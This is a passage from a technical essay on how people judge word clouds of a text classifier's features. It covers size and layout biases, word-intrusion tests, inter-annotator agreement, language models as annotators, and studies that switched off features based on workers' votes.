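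The bias comes from a word's width, not its number of letters. When two words had the same width, three extra letters made no difference. In the cloud for feature 17, "absolutely adored" could therefore look larger than "love my" even if "love my" produced a slightly higher value.

Letters that rise above or drop below the others, such as "h" and "g", caused larger errors. In an experiment with made-up words in type about 20 pixels high, accuracy at a one-pixel difference was 97% when the larger word also had the taller letters, but 68% when the smaller word had them. Such extreme pairs are rare in ordinary English, since only about 3% of the words that Alexander and colleagues considered had no letters of this kind.

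People made more mistakes when they had to find the largest word in a whole cloud, which was the most common task in the clouds that Hicke and colleagues collected. In one version of the experiment, the largest word was 5% larger than the next four. Participants found it 83% of the time when it was longer than those four words, and 57% of the time when it was shorter.

Alexander and colleagues call these biases consistent but surprisingly small. That seems right for naming a category, because a reader who wants to know what "love my" and "loved it" have in common doesn't need to see which phrase is 5% larger. However, their participants had a tutorial on the difference between type size and the area a word takes up, which many people who look at word clouds have not had.

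### Position, bars and lists

Felix and colleagues compared words arranged in rows, in columns and in a scattered layout like Wordle's. The best display depended on the task. In one study, 60 people estimated how much larger one word's value was than another's. Their estimates were more accurate when bars or circles showed the values than when type size or colour intensity did, and more accurate with columns than with the scattered layout. The best combination was bars in columns.

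In another study, a different group of 60 people searched for a given word among 50. They took about 1.2 seconds longer with the bars and circles than with type size or colour intensity, perhaps because the extra marks got in the way. They found words at the top left about 1.6 seconds sooner than words at the bottom right. When type size showed the value, they found large words faster than small ones.

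According to Hearst and colleagues, Felix and colleagues concluded that lists in a straight line worked best for finding the main concepts in a set of words. That task is closer to what annotators do with a classifier's words than estimating a value or searching for a word. Earlier results on this kind of task are mixed. Felix and colleagues describe a study by Rivadeneira and colleagues in which a plain list was also best for working out what a set of words was about, but Alexander and Gleicher found no difference between lists and clouds.

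### Choices for someone drawing a cloud

If annotators only have to name a category, the evidence gives little reason to scatter the words. Columns are easy to read, and most people preferred them in the experiments by Hearst and colleagues. Their advantage may be small with only one category and no time limit, but they don't seem to reduce accuracy. A scattered cloud may still make sense if the aim is to get people to look at it, since the typical cloud did comparably well on engagement.

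The position of words can affect which category readers find. If people tend to start at the top left, the first words they read may suggest a category that they then try to fit to the rest. Putting the highest-scoring words there is reasonable if the scores are reliable. A random layout makes the first words arbitrary, but generating a new layout for each annotator would at least prevent them all from starting with the same words.

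Larger type draws attention to the words that the model responds to most, but one very large word can crowd out the others. Hearst and colleagues raise this as an open question. The sizes they used differed only by a factor of two, whereas attribution scores can differ by much more. The designer can limit the range of sizes or base them on the square root of the score. Size differences that matter should be at least 20 to 25%, the point at which accuracy levelled off in experiments by Alexander and colleagues. If readers need the actual values, bars show them better. In all these cases, a short legend saying what size stands for would help.

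Colour is the easiest way to show groups, because the words can stay where they are. Random colours are a bad idea in a cloud that people will use to find a category, because readers may take them for groups. Some readers also can't tell colours apart. Hearst and colleagues tested their participants' colour vision before the second and third experiments, a check that isn't needed when words are grouped in columns.

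The hardest choice is which words to group. In the experiments by Hearst and colleagues, the groups were correct by design, so putting five words in a column gave readers part of the answer, that those words belonged together. But nobody knows the correct groups for feature 17. If the designer uses a general-purpose tool to group words of similar meaning, readers may name categories that come from the tool rather than the classifier.

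Suppose that feature 17 responds to any verb followed by "my", and that its cloud contains "love my", "adore my", "hate my", "despise my", "parked my" and "locked my". A layout by meaning would put "love my" and "adore my" in one column, "hate my" and "despise my" in another, and "parked my" and "locked my" in a third. Many readers would then say that the feature responds to affection, hatred and cars. They would be describing the columns accurately, but could easily miss that all six phrases contain "my".

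Readers sometimes notice an odd grouping. One participant in the study by Wang and colleagues liked the clusters but sometimes "couldn't tell why terms were included in specific clusters". A neat grouping that has nothing to do with the model would be harder to notice. Showing some annotators an ungrouped version only partly checks for this, because annotators who can't name a category may have missed a real one, as people often did with the Wordle layout.

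Any grouping is safer if it is based on numbers from the classifier that depend on what the filter has learned, such as the attribution scores. Word vectors are not always suitable, because in some networks they stay fixed whatever the filter learns. If most of the score goes to "my" in all six phrases, the designer can print "my" in darker type and leave the phrases in one list.

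## How to ask people what the words share, and how to score the answers

After drawing the cloud for feature 17, the engineer has to decide what to ask about it. The table compares five possible questions.

| Question | Correct answer | Chance level | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set meaningful? | None | Unknown without a comparison set | Coherence |
| What do these words have in common? | Known only if someone built the set around a category | Near zero if the category is known, otherwise undefined | Coherence |
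| Which class do these words suggest? | The class that the feature counts towards most | 1 divided by the number of classes | Coherence and part of faithfulness |
| What will the model predict for this text? | The model's output, right or wrong | The share of the model's most common output | Prediction |
| Which word does not belong? | The word added from outside | 1 divided by the number of words | Coherence |

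Annotators can say in seconds whether a set of words is meaningful, but their answers can't be marked right or wrong. An annotator who says "yes" to every cloud makes every cloud look coherent, so the share of "yes" answers means little unless the same annotators also judge sets of randomly chosen words.

A free label makes people commit to a category, but the answers are harder to score. In the experiments by Hearst and colleagues, "restaurant" was correct because they had built the clues around it. Feature 17 has no predetermined correct answer. If annotators write "affection", "liking something" and "opinions", the engineer has to decide whether to count these as the same answer, and agreement will be higher if she is lenient. "Opinions" would also fit a large share of the words in any restaurant review.

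If people are asked which class a word cloud points to, a researcher can score their answers against the classifier's weights. If the cloud's feature counts towards "positive", that is the correct answer. This question gives some evidence about faithfulness because it connects the words to what the classifier does with them. However, a wrong answer can mean either that the cloud is unclear or that the classifier uses what the words share, such as affection, in an unexpected way. People can also be right without finding a shared category. Someone who sees "loved it" and "free parking" may answer "positive" because both are good things.

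The model alignment rate is the share of people's guesses about the model's predictions that match its output. If the model classifies 80% of the test reviews as positive, someone who always answers "positive" scores 80% without looking at a cloud. With two classes, choosing equal numbers of reviews for each output lowers that score to 50%. But people can guess many of the predictions from the reviews themselves, so the study also needs a group that sees no clouds.

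### Word intrusion

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) introduced the best-known test with a correct answer in *Reading Tea Leaves*. They took the five most probable words of a topic from a topic model and added one intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. The intruder had to be probable in another topic so that people couldn't spot it just because it was rare. People saw the six words in random order and picked the one that did not belong. Most people pick "apple" from "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", but they tend to guess when the words have no clear link, as in "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire".

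The score for a topic, called model precision, is the share of people who find the intruder:

MP = Σ 1(i_s = ω) / S

Here S is the number of people, i_s is the word that person s picks, and ω is the intruder. The expression 1(i_s = ω) equals one if person s picks the intruder and zero otherwise. If seven of eight people find the intruder, the precision is 0.875.

With six words, a person who guesses has a 1 in 6 chance of being right. If ten people guess independently, the probability that five or more of them find the intruder is

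Σ C(10, x) × (1/6)^x × (5/6)^(10 − x), for x from 5 to 10

which is about 1.5%. C(10, x) is the number of ways to choose x people out of ten. An engineer who tests 200 clouds with no shared category and accepts those with a precision of at least 0.5 should therefore expect about three false passes. The probability that five or more people agree on *any* of the six words is about six times as high, roughly 9%. Real guesses may agree more often than this, because people may all be drawn to the same long or unusual word.

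Chang and colleagues tested three kinds of topic model on articles from *The New York Times* and Wikipedia, with eight Mechanical Turk workers for each task. The correlated topic model was generally the best at predicting the words of unseen documents, but it did worst on word intrusion. They suggest this may be because its topics are related to each other, so an intruder from one topic can seem to fit in another. A classifier might likewise get better at its own task while its groups of words make less sense to people.

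To use the test on feature 17, the engineer could take five of its top phrases and add a phrase that strongly activates another feature but hardly activates this one. All six would have to be the same size, because if type size showed the value of feature 17, the intruder would be the smallest and people could find it without reading the phrases.

Chang and colleagues ran a second test, topic intrusion, which connects the words to a text. People saw the title and opening sentences of a document alongside four topics. The model had given three of the topics high probability for that document and one low probability, and people had to pick the one with low probability. An engineer could similarly show a review alongside four clouds, three for features with high values on that review and one for a feature near zero. This would test whether readers can tell which features a review activates,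 which word intrusion does not test.

Chang and colleagues scored each answer by taking the log of the model's probability for the true intruder and subtracting the log of its probability for the topic the person chose. The best possible average is zero. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) points out that wrong answers barely lower this score if the model gives all topics nearly equal probabilities. For example, with probabilities of 0.010 for the true intruder and 0.011 for the chosen topic, the score is −0.095, close to perfect. Counting the correct answers avoids this problem.

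### Criticism of the intrusion test

A low precision doesn't always mean that people saw no category. One topic in the study by Chang and colleagues contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". The model assigned "taxis" to the topic, but 87.5% of the workers picked it as the intruder, so the precision was at most 0.125. That is below chance, even though people had clearly seen that the other words were about politics. Reporting how often people chose each word, as well as the precision, would distinguish this case from guessing.

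People can also fail because they don't know the words. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, repeated the test with newer topic models and asked people whether they were familiar with the words. They also asked people to rate how related a topic's words were, from 1 to 3. A topic about fungi, with words such as "basidia" and "hyphae", averaged 2.1 among people who didn't know the words and 2.6 among people who did. When Hoyle and colleagues left out the answers from people who didn't know the words, the scores of the model with the most obscure topics rose substantially.

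Chang and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by removing proper nouns, because the task had required too much encyclopaedic knowledge from early participants. That would be drastic for the BERT clusters, since many of them consist of names. Asking about familiarity keeps the names in, although people may overestimate what they know.

Some categories make sense only to readers who know the collection. One topic in the study by Hoyle and colleagues included "bedroom", "taxes", "broker" and "weeks", which are typical of property listings in *The New York Times*. Another included "condolences", "heartfelt" and "board_of_directors", which are typical of its death notices. Only 23% of people found the intruder in each, barely above chance (17%). But people who rated the words from the death notices gave them 2.6 out of 3. A classifier could easily learn such a feature, for example one for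 the usual phrases of a complaint letter.

Hoyle and colleagues conclude that annotators should know the subject and have a use for the categories. This answers the criticism well, but it is expensive. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) finds that researchers have rarely, if ever, used word intrusion on specialist collections, and names the cost of annotation as one of the main obstacles.

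Two tests of coherence can also favour different models. In the study by Hoyle and colleagues, a neural topic model did better on word intrusion, while a classical one did better on the ratings. The tests measure different things, since one stray word can ruin an intrusion score but a rater can ignore it. Researchers who use only one test should say so and not claim to have measured coherence in general.

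The choice of intruder also affects the score. *Topic representation* (2018) drew intruders from several sources, including the words ranked 11th to 100th in the same topic, which should be much harder to spot than words from an unrelated topic. For feature 17, "liked the" would be a very hard intruder and "last Tuesday" an easy one. Precision scores are comparable only if the researchers chose the intruders by the same rule. Using several intruders per cloud would make each score depend less on any one choice.

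An easy intruder can also make a mixed cloud look coherent. Suppose a cloud contains "loved it", "love my", "adored it", "free parking" and "easy parking", and the intruder is "last Tuesday". Most people would find the intruder because each of the other phrases is similar to at least one more, even though the five don't all belong to one category. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* proposes another task, topic word mixing, which tests whether people can recognise sets that mix words from different topics. The task is meant to measure how distinct topics are, but the same question might help to find features that respond to more than one kind of phrase.

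A more basic problem for classifiers is that the instructions tell people which similarities count. Hoyle and colleagues asked participants to ignore spelling and grammar. In their example, the intruder in "apple, apricot, anvils, peach" is "anvils", because it is not a fruit. If a feature responded to words that begin with "a", the intruder would be "peach", and every participant who followed the instructions would be wrong. If the engineer allowed all kinds of similarity, both answers would be defensible.

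### The annotation study of BERT's clusters

*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* took this broader approach. It defines a concept loosely as "a group of words that are meaningful", whatever the linguistic relation between them. Examples include names of ice-hockey teams, words that begin with "anti", and words that occur in a certain position in a sentence. A 2025 survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, still uses a similar definition.

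The BERT team randomly selected 279 of the 1,000 clusters from the model's final layer, and three annotators judged them. The annotators saw each word cloud with its source sentences and answered "yes", "no" or "don't know or can't judge" to the question "Is the cluster meaningful?" If they said "yes", they gave the cluster one or more labels, either new or from the list built up in earlier rounds. The team then resolved disagreements in a consolidation step.

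In the final result, 243 clusters (87.1%) were meaningful and 36 were not. If the sample is representative of the final layer, the rate for all 1,000 clusters is probably between about 83% and 91%. Annotators also judged whether a cluster and its sibling in the hierarchy would form a meaningful group together, and the answer was "yes" for 142 of 187 pairs (75.9%). The main text counts 174 distinct labels: 152 for meaning, 11 for spelling and similar surface features, 10 for word form and one for position in the sentence. (The appendix gives the total as 183.)

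A broad definition makes it easier to say "yes". If a random set of words has a 2% chance of fitting any one property, annotators who accept only that property would say "yes" to 2% of random sets, while those who accept 20 unrelated properties would say "yes" to about a third. Some of the properties in the BERT study were common in the data. In a separate automatic comparison, at least 90% of the words had the same part of speech in 297 of the 1,000 clusters, and the same pattern of capital letters in 229. An annotator could call any of these clusters meaningful without finding any shared meaning among the words.

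This probably explains only part of the 87.1%, because only a small minority of the published labels mention only spelling, grammar or position. However, many of the labels for meaning are also broad, such as "technology", "negative" and "number". The definition is also defensible, because BERT may well encode capitalization, and annotators who ignored it would miss something the model had learned.

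Other parts of the design may also have raised the rate. The growing list of labels gave annotators categories to look for. They also had the source sentences, so the result does not show what they would have found from the clouds alone. The instructions recommended "don't know or can't judge" for clusters that were "not understandable at all", although these are the clusters for which "no" is most likely to be the right answer.

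Most importantly, neither the main text nor the appendix describes a control in which annotators judged randomly chosen words, so the 87.1% has no baseline. If annotators had called 20% of random sets meaningful, the result would be impressive, but if they had called 80% meaningful, it would be weak evidence about BERT. *ConceptX* (2022) describes the same group's annotation platform, which includes the question about combining neighbouring clusters and automatically labels familiar linguistic categories to save human effort.

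### Fleiss' kappa and what agreement shows

The BERT study reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61 for the question of whether a cluster is meaningful. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among annotators, corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer, averaged over all clouds. P_e is the share of pairs who would agree if everyone answered at random, with each answer as common overall as it was in the real data. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

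The correction matters here because most answers were "yes". If 87.1% of answers are "yes" and the rest are "no", two independent answers match with a probability of 0.871² + 0.129², or about 0.775. The average observed agreement was 0.917, so the formula gives (0.917 − 0.775) / (1 − 0.775), or about 0.63, which is close to the published value.

But a table in the appendix shows that the 0.61 is the average of three comparisons, each between one annotator and the consolidated answer rather than between two annotators. Since the consolidated answer came from the annotators' own judgments, the 0.61 can overstate how well they agreed with each other.

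The difference could be large. Suppose the consolidated answer always followed the majority. When one of the three annotators disagrees with the other two, only that annotator differs from the consolidated answer, but two of the three pairs disagree. Pairs would therefore disagree 16.6% of the time, twice the published figure of 8.3%. With the same chance agreement as before, kappa would be about 0.26. The true kappa may well be higher, since the team does not say that it followed the majority, but 0.61 should not be read as agreement between independent annotators.

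Kappa can also be low when people hardly disagree. If 95% of answers are "yes", chance agreement is 0.905. Two annotators who agree on 90% of the clouds would then have a kappa slightly below zero. It helps to report the observed agreement and the share of each answer next to kappa.

Annotators could have a kappa of 1 and still be wrong. Seven of eight workers wrongly chose "taxis" as the intruder. Everyone could also agree on "affection" for a feature that responds to any verb followed by "my". Annotators share a language and much of their general knowledge, and they all look at the same cloud, so they can easily make the same mistake. Agreement shows that a question has a stable answer, but checking whether the answer is true of the model requires a separate test.

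### Many annotators on a few clouds

Researchers can collect a lot of judgments by showing a few clouds to many people. These judgments carry less information than their number suggests, because answers about the same cloud tend to be similar. The effective sample is the number of independent judgments that would give an equally precise average:

effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

N is the total number of judgments, m the number of annotators per cloud, and r the correlation between two judgments of the same cloud. The effective sample size is N when r is 0 and falls to the number of clouds when r is 1, because everyone then gives the same answer about a cloud.

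Three annotators who each judge 279 clusters produce 837 judgments. If the correlation r between judgments of the same cluster is, for illustration, 0.6, the effective sample is 837 / 2.2, or about 380. If 31 annotators each judged 27 clusters instead, the total would still be 837, but the effective sample would be 837 / 19, or about 44. Adding more annotators would barely help, because the effective sample would only approach the number of clusters divided by r, which is 45 here.

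*Keyword Assisted Embedded Topic Model* (2021) uses such a design. It reports 160 intrusion judgments for each of four topic models, but they come from only five topics, each shown with four different intruders to eight workers, or 32 judgments per topic. Even if r were only 0.2, the effective sample would be about 22 judgments per model. The best model scored over 6% higher than the next, but with so few topics, a lead of that size could easily be due to the choice of topics.

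Hoyle and colleagues seem to recommend the opposite, since they criticise the study by Chang and colleagues for having too *few* annotators per topic. They simulated comparisons between two models with 50 topics each, in which one model had four fewer coherent topics. To detect this difference 90% of the time, they needed 15 annotators per topic for ratings and 25 for word intrusion. (The main text gives 15 as the minimum for both tasks.)

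The two recommendations are compatible because they apply to different questions. If a convolutional network has thirty features and the engineer wants to know how many are coherent, she can't add more clouds, so only more annotators can make the answer more precise. If she wants to know whether a method generally produces coherent clouds, she needs more features, preferably from several networks. The formula applies to this second question. It doesn't account for one generous annotator saying "yes" to many clouds, which may make the effective sample even smaller than the formula gives.

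### Language models as annotators

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have long looked for automatic substitutes. For topic models, the usual substitute is a score based on how often a topic's words occur close together in a reference collection. Hoyle and colleagues surveyed 40 papers on neural topic models and found that none used human evaluations of coherence. When they compared automatic scores with human judgments, even the best scores were unreliable. For about a fifth of the differences the scores showed between models, human judgments showed no meaningful difference.

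Unlike these scores, language models can name the category. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?*, gave word clusters to ChatGPT and asked people to judge its labels. People found 90.7% of the labels acceptable, with a kappa of 0.71. They agreed much less on whether a label was accurate or imprecise (kappa 0.34). Compared with labels written by people, ChatGPT's were better for 82 clusters, equally good for 121 and worse for 58.

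These results measure the quality of the labels more than the quality of the clusters. Madsen and colleagues point out that a language model can write a fluent label for an incoherent group, and that a person can call a label reasonable without checking whether they would have thought of it themselves. Someone who reads "sports terms" above a cloud will look for sports terms. A stricter test is to have people write their own labels first and then compare them with the machine's.

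ChatGPT also named 21 of 26 clusters that people had called uninterpretable. It may have recognised obscure names that the annotators didn't know, or it may have made up categories. The prompt did not offer the answer that the words had nothing in common, which raises the chance that it made them up. ChatGPT also missed some groups based on grammar or spelling, so it did not simply label more clusters than the annotators did.

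Other prompts have the same weakness. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* uses a prompt whose first question is whether the model finds any relation between a highlighted word and a list of words, so the model can answer "no". But the next part is a request for a summary of "the most prominent relation among these words", which assumes that one exists. A better prompt would offer "no shared category" as an ordinary answer, and researchers could check how often the model gives that answer for random words.

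Newer studies use language models for more of this work, but it is not fully settled how well the models can replace people. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* describes work from 2025 in which classifiers and language models do word intrusion tasks and coherence ratings in place of people. Madsen and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate how relevant a label was to a passage of text. On matched samples, human ratings followed the model's but were about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale. This is fairly close agreement, but rating a label against a passage is easier than finding a category in a bare list of words.

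Madsen and colleagues argue that a language model cannot determine whether people would recognise a concept, so they also ran a human study. People labelled lists of words and rated their coherence. Of 303 responses, 55% called the list recognisable, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent. A machine's label had a 0.62 probability of scoring higher than a person's, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Machine labels can be slightly better than human ones even when people find many of the lists unclear, so a good label is not evidence that the words were coherent.

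Asking the same language model several times does not solve this. If it gives the same label every time, r is 1 in the formula above, and ten answers about a cloud count as one. Different language models may also share mistakes if they learned from similar texts.

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) uses a language model's labels more cautiously, as hypotheses for inspection. The language model labels each cluster from up to 20 frequent tokens, four sentences in which they occur and the words that the studied model most often predicted next. In a separate prompt, it classifies each concept as semantic, syntactic, mixed or "unclear". The paper does not use the labels to find the clusters, so a bad label cannot change which words are grouped together. Its counts of each type of concept still depend on the language model's answers.

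## Studies in which people judged a classifier from its word clouds

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used the classifier itself to check people's answers. When people's judgments counted against a feature, the researchers switched it off and measured how the network's predictions changed.

Ten Mechanical Turk workers judged the cloud for each of the thirty features in a convolutional network. For each task, the team trained three networks from different random starting points and averaged the results, so each task required 900 judgments. To switch off a feature, the team set its weights to zero in the second part of the network, then retrained the remaining weights in that part and left the features unchanged.

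### Ranking features by their clouds

In the first experiment, workers said whether a cloud conveyed mostly positive, partially positive, partially negative or mostly negative sentiment, or neither. Each answer received a score from −2 to 2, depending on how well it matched the network's use of the feature. For instance, if the weights counted the feature towards "negative", "mostly negative" scored 2 and "mostly positive" scored −2. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues averaged each feature's ten scores and ranked the top ten features A, the middle ten B and the bottom ten C.

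The team trained the networks on very few texts, so that some features would pick up useful patterns and others accidental ones. One task was to tell positive from negative restaurant reviews, with 500 training reviews, and the other was to sort product reviews into four categories, with 100. In the product task, workers picked a category or "none" for each feature, and an answer scored more points the more strongly the network counted the feature towards the chosen category. The table shows macro F1 after the team switched off each rank.

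| Features switched off | Restaurant reviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| A | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| B | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| C | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| A and B | 0.599 | 0.556 |
| A and C | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| B and C | 0.705 | 0.754 |

In both tasks, removing the A features lowered the networks' performance most, and removing the C features lowered it least. On restaurant reviews, the network scored 0.705 with only the ten A features, almost as high as the 0.732 it scored with all thirty, and 0.599 with only the ten C features. The workers' answers clearly gave information about which features the network needed.

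It is less clear that people improved the network. Removing the C features raised macro F1 on restaurant reviews by 0.011, but the standard deviation across the three networks was about 0.04. The same step slightly lowered macro F1 on product reviews.

The ranking also depends on the network's weights, because each score combines them with a worker's answer. The engineer could rank the same features without showing anyone a cloud, for example by multiplying the difference between a feature's weights by its average value. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did not compare the workers' ranking with an automatic one like this, or with a random choice of ten features to switch off. The experiment supports their conclusion that people can assess features from clouds, but it doesn't show how much the clouds added to the information in the weights.

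Two of the published clouds show how a feature could lose points. One had an average score of 1.2. Some workers called it positive, probably because it contained "delicious", and its weights matched that reading (0.137 for "positive" and −0.135 for "negative"). Another had an average score of −0.7. Some workers thought it was positive, but its weights were 0.209 for "positive" and 0.385 for "negative", so it counted slightly towards "negative". With a feature value of 3, it would divide the odds of "positive" by about 1.7. Under this scoring, the mismatch counts as a flaw in the network, although the workers could equally have misread the words.

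### A second category that the votes did not catch

The second experiment used networks with a known fault. One set classified short biographies as describing a surgeon or a nurse. Most surgeons in the training data were men and most nurses were women, so the networks tended to misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. Another set classified texts as abusive or not, and was trained on data in which texts about women were often labelled abusive.

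To measure the fault, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues compared the error rate for texts about each gender with the overall rate:

false-positive gap = |FPR − FPR_male| + |FPR − FPR_female|

For the biographies, FPR is the share of surgeons whom the network classifies as nurses. Suppose it makes this mistake for 6% of surgeons overall, 4% of male surgeons and 20% of female surgeons. The gap is then 0.02 + 0.14, or 0.16. The false-negative gap is the same sum for nurses whom the network classifies as surgeons.

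Workers now had three options for each cloud, such as "surgeon", "nurse" and "it could be either". The team switched off a feature unless the majority chose the class that its weights supported. The instructions firmly told workers not to treat gendered words as a sign of either class. This was sensible because a worker who answered "nurse" to a cloud of "she" and "her" would have agreed with the biased weights and voted to keep the feature.

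| | Biographies: false-positive gap | Biographies: false-negative gap | Biographies: macro F1 | Abuse: false-positive gap | Abuse: false-negative gap | Abuse: macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original networks | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| After the workers' votes | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| After one annotator's review | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

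On the biographies, the votes removed an average of 11.33 features per network and reduced both gaps considerably. In abusive-text detection, they removed 12 features, but the bias grew. Most of the increase was in the false-positive gap, which here concerns harmless texts wrongly labeled abusive. The bias also grew when the team tested the same networks on a separate collection of comments.

When Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues re-examined the clouds, they found phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". Most workers had said that these clouds pointed to an occupation, and the classifier's weights matched their answers, so the features stayed. The workers were right about the occupation, but the phrases also contained gendered words, and gender was what the experiment was supposed to remove. The clouds for abusive language had the same problem, with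 phrases such as "these girls are terrible".

The workers may still have noticed the gendered words. The instructions told them to disregard those words, and none of the three options let them report a second category, so a worker who found "his" suspicious would still have had to answer "surgeon". The experiment shows that answers to a question about the class can fail to reveal a second category, but it didn't test whether people would miss that category if asked what else the phrases had in common.

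The team then had one annotator recheck all the clouds and switch off every feature whose prominent phrases contained gendered words. On the biographies, this removed 12 features on average, hardly more than before, but both gaps shrank further. The improvement therefore came mostly from removing different features rather than more features. On abusive texts, the annotator removed 18 of the 30 features. The bias fell below its original level, but macro F1 dropped by 0.040. A feature that responds to both gender and abuse can only be kept or removed whole, so removing the bias also removes useful evidence.

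The annotator succeeded because the team, after seeing the first results, wrote a rule specifying what to look for. A program could have applied much the same rule, since Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues already had a list of 37 gendered words for finding texts about men and women. They suggest that their method can remove several kinds of bias at once, even ones nobody knew about beforehand. The second experiment counts against this, because the votes left many of the biased features in place even though everyone running it knew about the bias and the instructions mentioned it.

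Some of these features may also not have responded to gender at all. If most surgeons in the data are men, "his surgical expertise" will appear in the cloud of a filter that responds only to "surgical expertise". The engineer can test this by changing "his" to "her" and checking whether the filter's value changes. This takes less effort than collecting votes, but she has to suspect first that gender matters.

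The bias on abusive texts may have grown because the votes removed features that workers saw as irrelevant to abuse, so the retrained network relied more on the remaining features, many of which mixed abuse with gender. The team did not test this explanation.

### Recognising accidents in the training data

The third experiment gives the best evidence that people can add knowledge the network lacks. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks on 863 newsgroup posts to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Many of the prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as "Keith", "Gregg" and "Schneider". These names occurred often in the atheism posts, but anyone reading the cloud knows that a person's name does not make them an atheist.

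The workers' votes removed 14.33 features on average. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on other posts from the same newsgroups, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on a collection of web pages about the two subjects, where the F1 score for atheism alone rose by about 15 points. The network could not have learned from its training posts that the names were useless elsewhere, so this result, unlike the ranking in the first experiment, is hard to reproduce from the weights. Switching off fourteen random features would still have been a useful control, because a network with fewer features may adapt better to new texts regardless of which features are removed.

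The effect was much smaller for networks that had learned sentiment from reviews of clothes, shoes and jewellery. Removing the six features that workers voted against lowered macro F1 from 0.862 to 0.856 on reviews of the same kind and raised it from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews. It also rose a little on mixed product reviews and on restaurant reviews. One of the rejected features responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", which were common in positive reviews because parents wrote that their child loved the product. Such phrases do help predict positive reviews of children's clothes, so the workers were right to reject the feature only if the network will be used on other kinds of reviews.

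Checking a network this way takes more human judgments as the network grows. A standard BERT model has 768 features before its last layer, so having ten workers judge each feature's word cloud would take 7,680 judgments. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest switching off larger components instead, but those may be even more likely to mix several patterns.

### Valid evidence that looks wrong

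People can also reject words that are good evidence everywhere the classifier will be used. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied this with classifiers for Amazon reviews in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*. In reviews of car products, the word "fit" predicts a negative review because customers expect parts to fit and mostly mention it when one doesn't, although the prediction looks like a mistake. "Problems" predicts a positive review because satisfied customers write "no more problems".

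Qu and colleagues trained one classifier for each of five product categories, using 200,000 reviews per category. Each was a logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per word, and reached an F1 score of at least 0.90 on new reviews. They selected words with the most extreme weights that a language model classed as having the opposite sentiment to their weight or no clear sentiment. They kept only those whose removal made the classifier significantly worse, so that every word in the main test helped the classifier.

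Each of the 300 participants judged four such words. For each word, they chose the sentiment it conveyed and said whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The 50 participants who saw only the word chose the right sentiment 50% of the time, no better than chance. They chose the right sentiment and also accepted the word as strong evidence in only 25% of cases. Qu and colleagues picked the words for being puzzling, so these figures do not apply to ordinary words such as "great".

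If feature 17 belonged to a classifier for car products and its cloud contained "fit", "fits" and "fitting", most workers would probably call it positive. But the weights would count it towards "negative", so under the rule in the debugging experiments the workers' vote would switch it off, and the classifier would lose good evidence. Phrases can prevent this mistake, because a filter of width three might show "does not fit" where a cloud of single words would show only "fit".

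Qu and colleagues also tested what helps people understand such words. Some participants saw a pie chart of how many positive and negative training reviews contained the word. They judged its sentiment more accurately and were more willing to accept it as evidence, but had trouble describing situations in which someone would use it that way. Others saw 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word, which helped them describe such situations but did not significantly improve their judgment of its sentiment. A third tool showed common phrases, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes" for the word "minutes". Participants did best with the pie chart and either the reviews or the phrases.

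The engineer could print similar counts next to a cloud, but she could not tell from them whether a surprising word is an accident. Qu and colleagues separate real evidence from accidents by checking whether a word also helps on test data. But in the newsgroup experiment, the names of atheists passed that test. Removing them and the other rejected features lowered accuracy on new posts from the same newsgroups, and their harm was visible only on web pages from another source. To distinguish a word like "fit" from one like "Keith", she needs either texts from the places where the classifier will be used or a good explanation of why the word predicts the class.

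### Guessing a prediction from one cloud

The experiments so far concerned features or words in general, but Garg and colleagues asked people to guess individual predictions. They selected 19 sentences from film reviews, with roughly equal numbers of correct positive, correct negative, wrong positive and wrong negative predictions. For each sentence, they drew one cloud with their own method, which groups words by codebook vector, and another with the older clustering method. Fourteen annotators guessed from each cloud whether the model had predicted "positive" or "negative", without seeing the sentence or its correct label, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

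| | Codebook vectors | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses that matched the model | 78.20% | 54.14% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.864 | 0.59 |
| Average confidence | 8.44 | 5.98 |
| Effective number of judgments (own calculation) | about 22 | about 31 |
| Rough 95% interval for the matching rate (own calculation) | 61–96% | 37–72% |

The last two rows are not from Garg and colleagues, who give no margin of error. They come from the formula for correlated judgments, with kappa standing in for the correlation between two judgments of the same cloud. For the codebook vectors, this gives

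266 / (1 + 13 × 0.864) ≈ 22

Kappa measures how similar the annotators' answers were, but the formula requires the correlation between annotators being right on the same review. If both answers were equally common, that correlation would be about 0.80 for the codebook vectors instead of 0.864. The effective number would rise only to about 23, so using kappa instead makes little difference.

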